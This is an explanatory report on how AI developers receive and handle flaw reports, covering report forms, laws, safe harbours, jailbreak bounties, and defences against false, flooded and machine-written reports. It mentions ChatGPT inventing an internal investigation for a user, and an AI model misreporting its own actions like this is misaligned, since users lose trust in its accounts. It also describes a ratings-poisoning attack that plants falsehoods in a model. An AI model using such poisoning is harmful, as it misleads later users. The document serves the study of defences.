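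The comparison with short conversations is weak evidence that length matters. If length made no difference, three failures among 20 conversations would all fall in the ten long ones about one time in ten. The engineer should therefore test short conversations too.

A researcher might report how often a failure occurs, but the developer should make this optional for ordinary users and measure it after the report arrives. Few parents would hold 20 conversations to measure it with a chatbot that had just endangered their child. An in-product form can record the version, time and conversation number automatically, so the parent can explain what the developer's records don't contain, which is what was wrong and what the right answer would have been.

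### Where the report goes

At a large AI company, the right team to handle a report may be security, privacy, safeguards or user support. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted clear routes to each of these teams. Users shouldn't have to know which team is responsible, so a single form could choose the team based on the type of impact. Some developers also asked for the user's country because their legal duties depend on it.

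Reports of flaws that affect several companies are harder to route. The template's designers propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to the affected developers, companies that host models, makers of apps and government agencies. The public would learn of a flaw later, after a delay for repairs. The center could decide how long that delay should be, but it would also hold a collection of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal.

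By default, FLARE-AI's server doesn't store reports, and users can download a report without sending it to anyone. The file is in a format that other organisations' software can read, and FLARE-AI can convert it for several existing databases. The drawback is that without a central collection, FLARE-AI itself can't add up thirty reports of the same wrong dose, so one of the recipients has to collect them and look for a pattern.

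In the last step, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, potentially dozens, based on the system and type of flaw, and the user decides which to keep. In the demonstration that Zhu and colleagues released on July 1, 2026, this step mostly produced a file and a list of suggested recipients, because few organisations were accepting deliveries yet. No later public account appears to show that the rest of the routing works, so it is safer to also send the file directly to the developer.

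One of FLARE-AI's routes sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has long experience with software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the university's experts will review reports and, if they see a need, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. This route suits a jailbreak that works on several models, but it fits the wrong dose less well because the center's own form is for vulnerabilities.

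Who should receive a report first depends partly on whether the information would help an attacker. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of vulnerabilities that malicious people could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. An early public warning about the dosing error would not help attackers and could protect other children. The developer might still ask for a few days to check that the report is correct.

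Sending every report to every possible recipient would create problems. Wei and Heim report that 22 US agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate each other, and that such fragmentation makes the data hard to combine. In other industries, national and international systems concentrate on severe incidents and those that a whole industry could learn from, while local systems handle the rest. If AI reporting worked this way, the developer would keep reports of isolated mistakes and pass on a dosing error that turned up in several companies' products.

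### What the law requires

Some laws require companies or public authorities to give people a way to report. Others require developers to tell the authorities about failures they know of. A developer could report every serious incident to a regulator and still have no form for its users.

According to Wei and Heim, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. The table covers the rules in China, the EU and California, along with the EU's voluntary code.

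| Rules | Channel for users or the public | Reports from developers |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 regulation on generative AI | Companies must give users a way to report problems | Illegal content, to the government |
| EU AI Act | Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act | Serious incidents, to national authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories may monitor models by collecting feedback from end users, among other methods | Serious incidents, to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
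| California's SB 53 | The state must provide a way to report critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, to the state |

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets people and organisations complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, if they have grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act. A parent with evidence that an AI system stated a wrong dose might not know which provision, if any, the developer had breached, so this right is a poor substitute for a form that accepts reports of faulty answers.

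Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as certain tools for hiring or medical care, must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. They normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, or less in the most serious cases, and may send an incomplete report first. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, but developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must already report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55.

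The EU's code of practice describes how developers of such models can meet their duties. Its examples of ways to monitor a model after release include end-user feedback, reporting channels and bug bounties. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can choose other monitoring methods, so the code encourages a channel for user reports but doesn't guarantee one.

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include events such as a catastrophic harm or an injury caused by loss of control over a model, but almost certainly not a child's overdose after a mistake with units.

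According to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, a proposed US bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database. FLARE-AI doesn't currently format reports for any particular regulator, so a developer can't use it to fulfil a legal duty.

Experience with data breach laws suggests that reporting duties can work if the definitions are tight. Wei and Heim cite a study that found laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

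A duty to report can also give a developer a reason not to look for incidents, since it only has to report those it knows about. A law could counter this by also requiring the developer to give users a way to report incidents. Of the rules in the table, only China's require this.

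## Protecting and rewarding people who report honestly

Before reporting a failure, people weigh the risks to themselves against what the report might achieve. The parent who spotted the wrong dose risks losing a few minutes and some privacy, but a tester who has bypassed a chatbot's safeguards risks a ban or a lawsuit, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) confirms. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, AI companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws.

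In an invented example, a tester values their account at $2,000 and sees a 5% chance of losing it if they report a fault, an expected loss of $100. Writing the report takes $20 worth of time, which brings the expected cost to $120. The tester values a repair at $300 but sees a 20% chance of one, so the expected benefit is $60. A credible promise that cut the chance of a ban to 1% would lower the expected cost to $40, and the tester would report. The tester would also report if the developer were known for repairing half of all reported faults, because the expected benefit would rise to $150. The parent doesn't expect a ban, so only evidence that the developer acts on reports is likely to matter to them.

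### Anonymous, confidential and named reports

A developer can reduce the risk by limiting who learns the reporter's identity.

| Type of report | Candour | Follow-up questions | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous: only the reporter knows who sent it | Usually highest | Impossible, unless the form provides a private way to reply | Hardest to limit, since one person can pose as many |
| Confidential: the recipient knows but keeps the name from others | High if people trust the recipient | Easy | The recipient can recognise repeat senders |
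| Named: everyone who reads the report sees the name | Lowest if people fear retaliation | Easy | Easiest to deter |

Wei and Heim review studies of other industries that support much of this. Some people fear being identified even when a reporting system is anonymous. A lack of confidentiality may change which kinds of incidents people report, as well as how many. Anonymous reports may also be less reliable, and investigators may be unable to ask the sender questions.

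A developer can't easily offer anonymity to people who use a report button inside a chatbot, because the conversation number links the report to an account. The developer can honestly offer confidentiality instead. A small team would be able to see whose account it was, and the engineers would get the conversation without the account details.

People who want to stay anonymous need a separate form. Longpre and Appel recommend one that lets these reporters talk to the developer while staff reproduce and fix the flaw, which a plain email address doesn't support. The form could issue a random case number that the reporter uses to return and answer the engineers' questions.

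Companies that promise confidentiality need rules for sharing reports with other companies. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gives a third party a researcher's name or contact details only with the researcher's written permission. It may share the substance of a report without those details, but only after it has notified the researcher and the third party has promised not to sue. AI developers could use the same rules for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

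### How the aviation system protects pilots

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System combines confidentiality, anonymity and limited immunity. It grew out of the investigation of a fatal 1974 crash in which a TWA crew misunderstood air traffic control and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2017), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learned of the near miss at the time but had no way to tell other airlines about it.

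The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends a report to NASA. The form includes an identification strip with the sender's details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still on them.
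3. For all other reports, NASA staff can use the strip to contact the sender with questions. They then stamp it with the time, return it as a receipt and keep no copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the sender or other people in the report. If the hazard is urgent, it alerts the FAA and others once it has removed these details.

This order lets NASA ask questions while the report is confidential and then make it anonymous. A chatbot developer could similarly keep a reporter's contact details until engineers have reproduced the fault, then delete them. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

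Pilots get two protections. One is the ban on using reports to punish anyone, which extends to information derived from them but not to crimes and accidents. The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
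- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that a pilot filed a report. The penalty waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report, and they often file to qualify for it, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA ASRS Reports*.

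### Why chatbot users are not like pilots

The waiver is valuable to pilots because they can't fly without a certificate. Most chatbot users have no licence to lose, and the parent who got the wrong dose hasn't broken any rule, so offering them immunity wouldn't give them a reason to report.

Pilots have also trained in the correct procedure and can describe a departure from it in terms other pilots understand. Few chatbot users could explain how the model went wrong, so a developer has to do more of the investigation itself.

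Pilots are few and licensed, which also makes the rules enforceable. The FAA can check whether a pilot has broken a rule in the past five years, but someone banned from a chatbot may be able to open a new account within minutes. If first offences were forgiven, that person could be forgiven every time.

User reports about AI systems are also harder to anonymize. An account of two aircraft passing too close together is still useful without the pilots' names, but a long conversation with a chatbot may mention the user's illnesses, workplace and family quarrels, and an engineer may need those details to reproduce the failure.

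Many people who test a chatbot's safeguards need their accounts for work, much as pilots need their licenses. But these testers break the rules on purpose, and the FAA's waiver covers only inadvertent violations. A developer that copied the waiver exactly would protect people who set off a safeguard by accident but not researchers who deliberately tried to defeat it.

If monitoring software flagged a tester's account, staff could still use the dated receipt to check whether the tester had already reported the jailbreak, and count that in their favour. The team that bans accounts could also agree not to search reports for people to punish, much as the FAA doesn't ask NASA for names.

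### The terms of a safe harbour

Deliberate testing needs its own terms. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, announced standard safe-harbour terms for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). The table compares the terms of HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which is mainly for security researchers.

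| Clause | HackerOne's standard terms | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing covered | Good-faith tests for flaws, vulnerabilities or unintended outcomes in the company's own AI systems | Technical vulnerabilities in Anthropic's websites, apps and other systems, but not red-teaming of its models |
| Conduct excluded | For example, withholding findings until paid, needless damage, taking sensitive data, copying the system for a rival product | For example, disrupting services, attacking other people's accounts, keeping data, making threats |
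| Accounts | Limited exemption from terms of service that would interfere with the research | No promise |
| Legal action | None by the company, and support for the researcher's claim of good faith if someone else sues | None by the company |
| Who judges good faith | The company and the researcher together | Anthropic alone |

The entry on who judges disputes for HackerOne comes from a separate explanation, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to best practices and standards, and it says a company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively. This is fairer than letting the company decide alone, but HackerOne names no arbitrator. AI testing also has fewer settled practices than ordinary security research, so the two sides may not agree on which standard applies.

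Anthropic invites people who find jailbreaks to email it the details, but it excludes red-teaming from the policy that contains its promise not to sue. Anthropic used nearly the same wording in the rules for its public bug bounty in May 2026. Even researchers covered by the policy could lose their accounts, because Anthropic promises only not to take legal action.

OpenAI goes further in one respect, because its security bounty rules, as of November 2025, extend safe harbour to researchers who study model behaviour and follow the policy. The bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks. Researchers must use their own accounts, avoid harming other users and keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI permits publication.

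Other companies offer safe harbours that don't clearly cover AI behaviour. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as testing for security flaws, so a researcher who showed that a chatbot gives wrong drug doses might not qualify. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

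A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

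HackerOne's definition also doesn't cover people who weren't testing anything. Someone who asks an innocent question and gets instructions for a weapon has found a flaw by accident, and might worry that the conversation looks like misuse. GitHub's terms protect accidental as well as good-faith violations of its bounty policy. A chatbot developer could adopt the same wording and add a sentence that neither company offers: "We will not suspend your account because of a conversation you report to us, unless we have other evidence of misuse."

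### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI and Anthropic pay the most for security flaws and for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. The table lists their main programmes and the highest advertised reward for each.

| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security vulnerabilities | $100,000 | Jailbreaks excluded |
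| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks, ways around account controls | $7,500 | Jailbreaks excluded |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Application and secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Application and secrecy agreement |

The figure for OpenAI's security programme comes from DIGIT, and the figure for its safety programme comes from a news summary, Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology programme permanent and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The Anthropic terms come from its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Anthropic also runs a public bounty for faults in its infrastructure and code, which excludes harmful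 answers and hallucinations.

OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in an early test of the classifiers that guard Claude, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to find a universal jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. Divided across all those hours, one full payment would have been less than $5 per hour.

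A later challenge had eight levels and drew 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chats with the model. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another with a nearly universal one, and two with several separate jailbreaks. These results show that a bounty can draw a lot of skilled work to a narrow question, but not how many of the people who found other flaws reported them.

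Bounties can also draw effort away from failures that hurt ordinary users. Suppose a researcher has a free week and sees a 2% chance of winning $50,000 for a biological jailbreak, an expected reward of $1,000. Spending that week testing how a chatbot responds to users' delusions would probably earn nothing. Paying most for biology may still be right, because one successful attack could be catastrophic. But the number of submissions depends on the rewards as well as the risks.

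The detailed rules further limit which reports earn payment. In its safety programme, OpenAI pays for reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. If it applied that threshold to medical advice, it would reject the dosing error that appeared in three of ten long conversations. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes another rule, under which OpenAI pays for "bug fixes" but not "general product improvements". A chatbot's tendency to flatter people could easily fall into the second category.

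Anthropic's public bounty pays only the first person to report a given vulnerability. This prevents the company from paying repeatedly for the same work, but it gives people a reason to keep half-finished findings to themselves. It would also be a poor rule for user reports, because even the thirtieth report of an AI system giving the same wrong dose is useful evidence.

Longpre and Appel want developers to extend their bounties to safety and trustworthiness. A developer could pay for particularly useful reports after confirming the flaw, since paying everyone who presses a report button would attract worthless submissions. It could also set aside money for neglected subjects, such as medical advice in long conversations, and change the subjects every few months.

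### The price of secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their biology programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Anthropic forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them.

Keeping a jailbreak for biological weapons secret makes sense while it still works, but permanent secrecy is harder to justify because outsiders can't check whether the repair worked and other developers may have the same weakness. In its policy for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to report a vulnerability separately to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. But under its model safety bounty, participants need express consent to share a jailbreak with anyone outside the programme.

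Someone who doesn't want to sign an agreement can use a public form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). The form accepts only reports of universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats, and Anthropic mentions no reward for using it. People can report other safety problems to an email address listed in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

A better agreement would let participants report a problem to other affected developers immediately through a secure channel. It would also set a date after which participants could publish a description of it that leaves out the prompts and the dangerous answers.

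### Replies and publication

A reply costs much less than a bounty and may matter more to most people. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and do its best to keep the researcher informed. OpenAI promises to respond promptly at first, and to explain in detail if it lowers the priority of a finding. Both offer public credit in some cases.

These promises cover people who report vulnerabilities, but not users like Allan Brooks. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can't answer every report personally, but its software can send a receipt with a case number. NASA sends a receipt to people who report to the aviation system, even though fewer than 20% of reports enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

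The developer should later tell the reporter what it decided. "We reproduced this and are working on a fix" and "we could not reproduce this" are both useful replies, and after the second, the reporter can send the missing detail. If the chatbot followed a deliberate policy, the reply should identify it. The developer can send the same answer to everyone who reported the same fault.

Reporters also need a way to challenge a wrong decision. OpenAI's explanations give researchers something to argue against, whereas Anthropic reserves the right to decide alone whether a vulnerability exists. An appeal is most useful if someone other than the first reviewer reads it. To keep the workload manageable, a developer could guarantee a second reviewer for appeals about serious harm and require new evidence for other appeals.

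Publication needs a deadline because a developer that controls the timing can delay embarrassing disclosures indefinitely. OpenAI aims to authorise the release of vulnerability details within 90 days of receiving a report, but does not commit to doing so. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written notice, and its policy sets no deadline for giving it.

A reasonable rule would let the reporter publish after 90 days unless the developer explains why it needs longer. The coordination centre that Longpre and Appel propose could judge requests for more time, so that neither the developer nor the reporter would make the final decision. For behaviour that no single fix will remove, such as flattery, the developer could publish a warning while it continues to work on the problem.

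### The case against these protections

The main objection to a safe harbour is that attackers will misuse it. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. OpenAI says it needs rules of engagement to distinguish good-faith hacking from malicious attacks.

Supporters answer that the protection is conditional. HackerOne's terms require testers to avoid harm and cover only research that they report to the company, so an attacker who wanted protection would have to hand over the jailbreak. Longpre and Appel propose that developers give up legal action only when there is no evidence that a researcher broke the rules, so a company could still pursue someone who sold the jailbreak or used it to steal data.

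An attacker could report one jailbreak and keep two others secret, or report it only after obtaining what they wanted. A safe harbour should therefore protect testing but leave the developer free to block dangerous answers and investigate what someone did with them. Its exemption from the terms of service also shouldn't give people general permission to continue after a warning.

For the most dangerous subjects, developers can separate testers from attackers in advance. Anthropic gives accepted participants in its model safety bounty free access to a version of its latest model that they may use only for authorised red-teaming. Its staff then know which traffic to expect, and testers have less reason to risk their ordinary accounts. But participants have to apply, which excludes people who discover a problem by chance.

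Developers also worry that researchers will publish too early, especially when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Anthropic asks to coordinate the timing of publication to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. A fixed delay that can be extended addresses much of this concern, and researchers can often warn the public about a problem without publishing the prompt.

A safe harbour may also help the company that offers it. HackerOne points out that some privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised access. If a company has clearly authorised a researcher's test, it may have a better case that the researcher's access to data wasn't a breach it had to report.

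## Resisting false, coordinated and machine-written reports

Rewards and protections for honest reporters can also attract people who send false reports. A developer has to limit the damage without turning away someone like the parent with the medicine bottle, who may report only one fault in their life and has little proof.

*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (Laufer and Grupen, 2022) lists the ways people abuse public reporting systems. Some people send false reports to hurt somebody else. Others want to make the system's data useless or waste its staff's time, and some exaggerate a real complaint to get attention sooner. Most documented examples come from social media, hotlines and software projects, but an AI developer could face all of these problems.

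### Mass flagging and flooding

Meta defines mass reporting as a coordinated effort to get accounts or content wrongly removed, typically to silence people. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Its members used mostly real and duplicate accounts to file hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets.

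False reports about a chatbot could target a subject instead of a person. People who dislike accurate answers about a massacre might report them as harmful until the chatbot stops giving them. There seems to be no public record of anyone trying this on a chatbot's developer. The tactic works best when software acts on the number of complaints. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023) points out that some platforms hide heavily reported content until a moderator can review it, which gives groups a reason to report whatever they dislike.

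Other attackers flood the channel. In 2017, opponents of VOICE, a US government hotline about crimes by immigrants, called to report UFOs, play music or stay silent. Laufer and Grupen analysed 5,164 call logs and found that the spam covered more topics and ran longer than the real reports. Within each topic the wording was fairly similar, which suggests that callers had coordinated.

Such attacks can happen even where most people report honestly. The question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers let users flag as many posts as they liked and didn't penalise false flags. But *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that users who flagged more posts also had more valid flags, and concluded that people generally weren't exploiting the system. The study is old, and people had less to gain from silencing someone on Yahoo Answers than from silencing a government's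 critics.

### Fabricated evidence

A chatbot transcript is ordinary text, so anyone can invent one, perhaps to embarrass a company, support a lawsuit or win a bounty. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a fake transcript in a developer's reporting channel, but software projects have received similar fakes.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he showed a machine-written report of a supposed security flaw in curl. The function named in it didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the record of a debugging session was made up.

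The person who sends such a report may believe it. Stenberg thinks many people who sent curl false reports wanted to help and had trusted an AI tool too much. The same could happen to a user who asks a chatbot to write their complaint about it. ChatGPT invented an internal investigation for Allan Brooks, and it could also invent a date or an error message for a report.

### Machine-written reports at curl

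curl has received both worthless and useful machine-written reports in large numbers. The table draws mainly on Stenberg's posts, including *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) and *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

| Period | Security reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | What curl did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | About 6 a month | 15% | Paid for confirmed vulnerabilities |
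| 2025 | About 2 a week by July | Under 5% | Kept paying, banned people who sent machine-written nonsense |
| January 2026 | 7 within 16 hours at one point | Not published | Ended the bounty |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the rate of 2025 | 15–16% | Went back to HackerOne, the platform it had left in January |
| July 2026 | None accepted | None | Closed the channel for a month |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not published | Moved less serious reports into public view |

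The January figure comes from ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, and the October figure from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026.

In 2025, each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours. The team could dismiss the worst reports within minutes, but long, well-presented reports that turned out to be wrong did the most damage.

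Stenberg suspected that bounties were attracting junk reports, and report quality did recover after he stopped paying them. But according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he attributes the recovery mostly to better AI tools, because many other projects saw the same improvement. Bounties also can't fully explain the earlier flood, since Ruby, Node and Rails paid them too and their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly.

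By October 2026, every recent report to curl had involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the advice to ignore AI-assisted reports because doing so would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed. A chatbot developer that rejected machine-written reports would also exclude honest people who use AI because they struggle to write in English.

Accurate reports can still overstate a problem. In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans free software for weaknesses sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

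Stenberg also observed that AI tends to find bugs that no user has run into, while users report what went wrong when they tried to do something. A developer that let machine-written reports crowd out human-written ones would lose much of what makes user reports different from automated red-teaming.

### Ratings that poison training

Ratings need protection too if a developer trains on them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could teach a model something false using only prompts and ratings. Because the attacker can't write the model's answers, they prompt it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then give a high rating only to the false one. If the developer trains on those ratings, the model may later repeat the falsehood to other people.

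In the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 10% came from the attacker and the rest were ordinary feedback. The attacker was trying to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The model chose the false answer to 5% of multiple-choice questions about the animal before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had included the question that later users would ask. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so that test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

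Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the effect. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of false answers from 34% to 73%. A determined person could submit 100 ratings in a day. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their proportion, because ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract the poisoned ones.

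The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. After training on up to 5,000 ratings, with up to 40% of them poisoned, the model fell back on what it already knew about the animal and the financial news. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Unsafe programming habits were easier to teach, and 60% of the programs the model wrote after the standard attack had the intended weakness. The researchers describe the results of a second training method as comparable, but its figures were far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for answers the model wrote itself.

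They didn't train any commercial model on poisoned ratings, and companies may have defences that outsiders can't test. Theory is also somewhat reassuring. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis showing that an attacker who adds false preferences to a training set may need many of them. But some attackers may be able to alter existing preferences instead, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) finds a lack of research on defences against attacks meant to teach a model a chosen behaviour.

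### Why filtering is hard

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports, of which 200 (2%) are serious and true and the rest are false. A filter that catches 90% of the true reports and passes 5% of the false ones will pass 180 true reports and 490 false ones. Only about 27% of the reports it passes are true, even though it classifies about 95% of all reports correctly.

The filter is still useful, since staff read 670 reports instead of 10,000. But if each report took three people half an hour, the low end of curl's experience, the 490 false ones would take 735 working hours. Twenty serious and true reports would also go unread.

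A second filter with the same error rates would leave 162 true reports and about 25 false ones, so 87% of the remaining reports would be true. Between them, the two filters would discard 38 of the 200 true reports. These figures assume that the filters make unrelated mistakes, but two language models that judge reports by their style may well misjudge the same ones.

If an attacker sends another 10,000 false reports and the filter passes 5% of them, the share of true reports among those that pass falls from 27% to 15%. The attacker can also rewrite rejected reports until some get through. Much of the VOICE spam was easy to recognise from its topic alone, but Laufer and Grupen warned in 2022 that language models could help people write false reports that resemble true ones.

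### Why copies are weak evidence

Several reports of the same fault should make a developer more confident that it exists than one report would, but only if people noticed it separately. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms, and that a person is four times as likely to report this if the fault exists as if it doesn't. Each independent report multiplies the odds by four, so three reports raise them from 1:99 to 64:99, a probability of 39%. Three copies of one report count as a single report, so they raise the odds only to 4:99, a probability of about 4%.

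Five independent reports would raise the probability that the fault is real to 91%. An attacker with five accounts could therefore make a developer that only counts reports just as confident in a fault that probably doesn't exist.

Honest people can also send duplicate reports. Elektroniktidningen reports that maintainers sometimes receive exactly the same flaw several days in a row, and in his slides, Stenberg attributes duplicates to people running the same tools. If the tool is wrong, all of their reports are wrong. A viral post can have a similar effect when readers report the fault without having seen it themselves. Readers who reproduce it in their own conversations add evidence, but they know what to look for and may ignore the times it doesn't happen.

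Attackers can also make their accounts look independent. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users write corrections to posts and looks for agreement among raters with different points of view. It infers those points of view from past ratings, so an attacker can give each account a different rating history. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimates from past data that attackers could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold for agreement with fewer than ten ratings. X has since added a filter based on a population sample as a defence.

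### Checking the evidence

The easiest way to expose a fabricated transcript is to compare it with the developer's own record. If the report includes a conversation number, software can do this in seconds. A match proves only that the chatbot gave the answer, and the user may have led it to do so. The falsehoods in Hillel and colleagues' experiment would match, because the model did write them. Staff therefore also need to read the user's earlier messages.

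Some honest people can't pass this check, such as users' relatives, anonymous reporters and customers whose conversations the developer doesn't store. The developer should mark their reports as unconfirmed instead of false and look for other evidence.

A fault that engineers can reproduce is real whatever the reporter's motives, so even a malicious report can be useful. But requiring reproduction is unfair to people who report rare faults, faults in a version that no longer exists, or harm that developed over weeks of conversation. Stenberg observes that AI tools can now produce a working demonstration of a software flaw after a prompt or two, which used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work. Requiring a demonstration would therefore do little to stop machine-written reports, and it would exclude a parent who can't produce one.

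### Limiting and grouping reports

A filing limit keeps one account from sending thousands of reports. In October 2026, the curl project limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI. A similar limit on chatbot reports could block a researcher with hundreds of transcripts or a hospital whose clinicians share an account, so the developer should be willing to raise it on request.

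Limits on reports have little effect if people can open new accounts. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), which studies attacks on sites that rank AI models by users' votes, suggests that such sites may need to make voters log in and verify themselves. Requiring this of people who report would exclude those who will only do so anonymously. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report, perhaps with a refund for good ones. He decided against it because international payments and refunds would create work, and because some people with real findings wouldn't pay.

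Asking people to declare whether they used AI doesn't work for long. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, the curl project tried this, and people told the truth for three or four reports before they stopped admitting they had used AI.

Grouping near-copies helps with both floods and honest duplicates. Software can convert each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group reports with similar numbers, as Laufer and Grupen did with the VOICE logs. The developer can count a group as little more than one report until it finds signs that the reports are independent, such as separate conversations in which the fault occurred.

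Parents who get the same wrong dose will naturally describe it in similar words, and a patients' association may give its members a template. If the developer deleted all but one of their reports, it would lose real evidence. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found an extreme case in a public rating system for AI agents, where removing all the feedback that looked coordinated left many agents with no ratings. A developer should therefore keep similar reports, label them as a group and let staff split the group again.

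Attackers can avoid grouping by having a language model reword each report. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) propose first comparing the overall spread of ratings with the spread expected in normal conditions, without looking at who gave them. Their method then checks which accounts keep turning up where ratings look distorted. A real fault in a new model would also distort the ratings, so the result should prompt an investigation rather than a ban on everyone who complained that day.

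### Weighting reporters by their record

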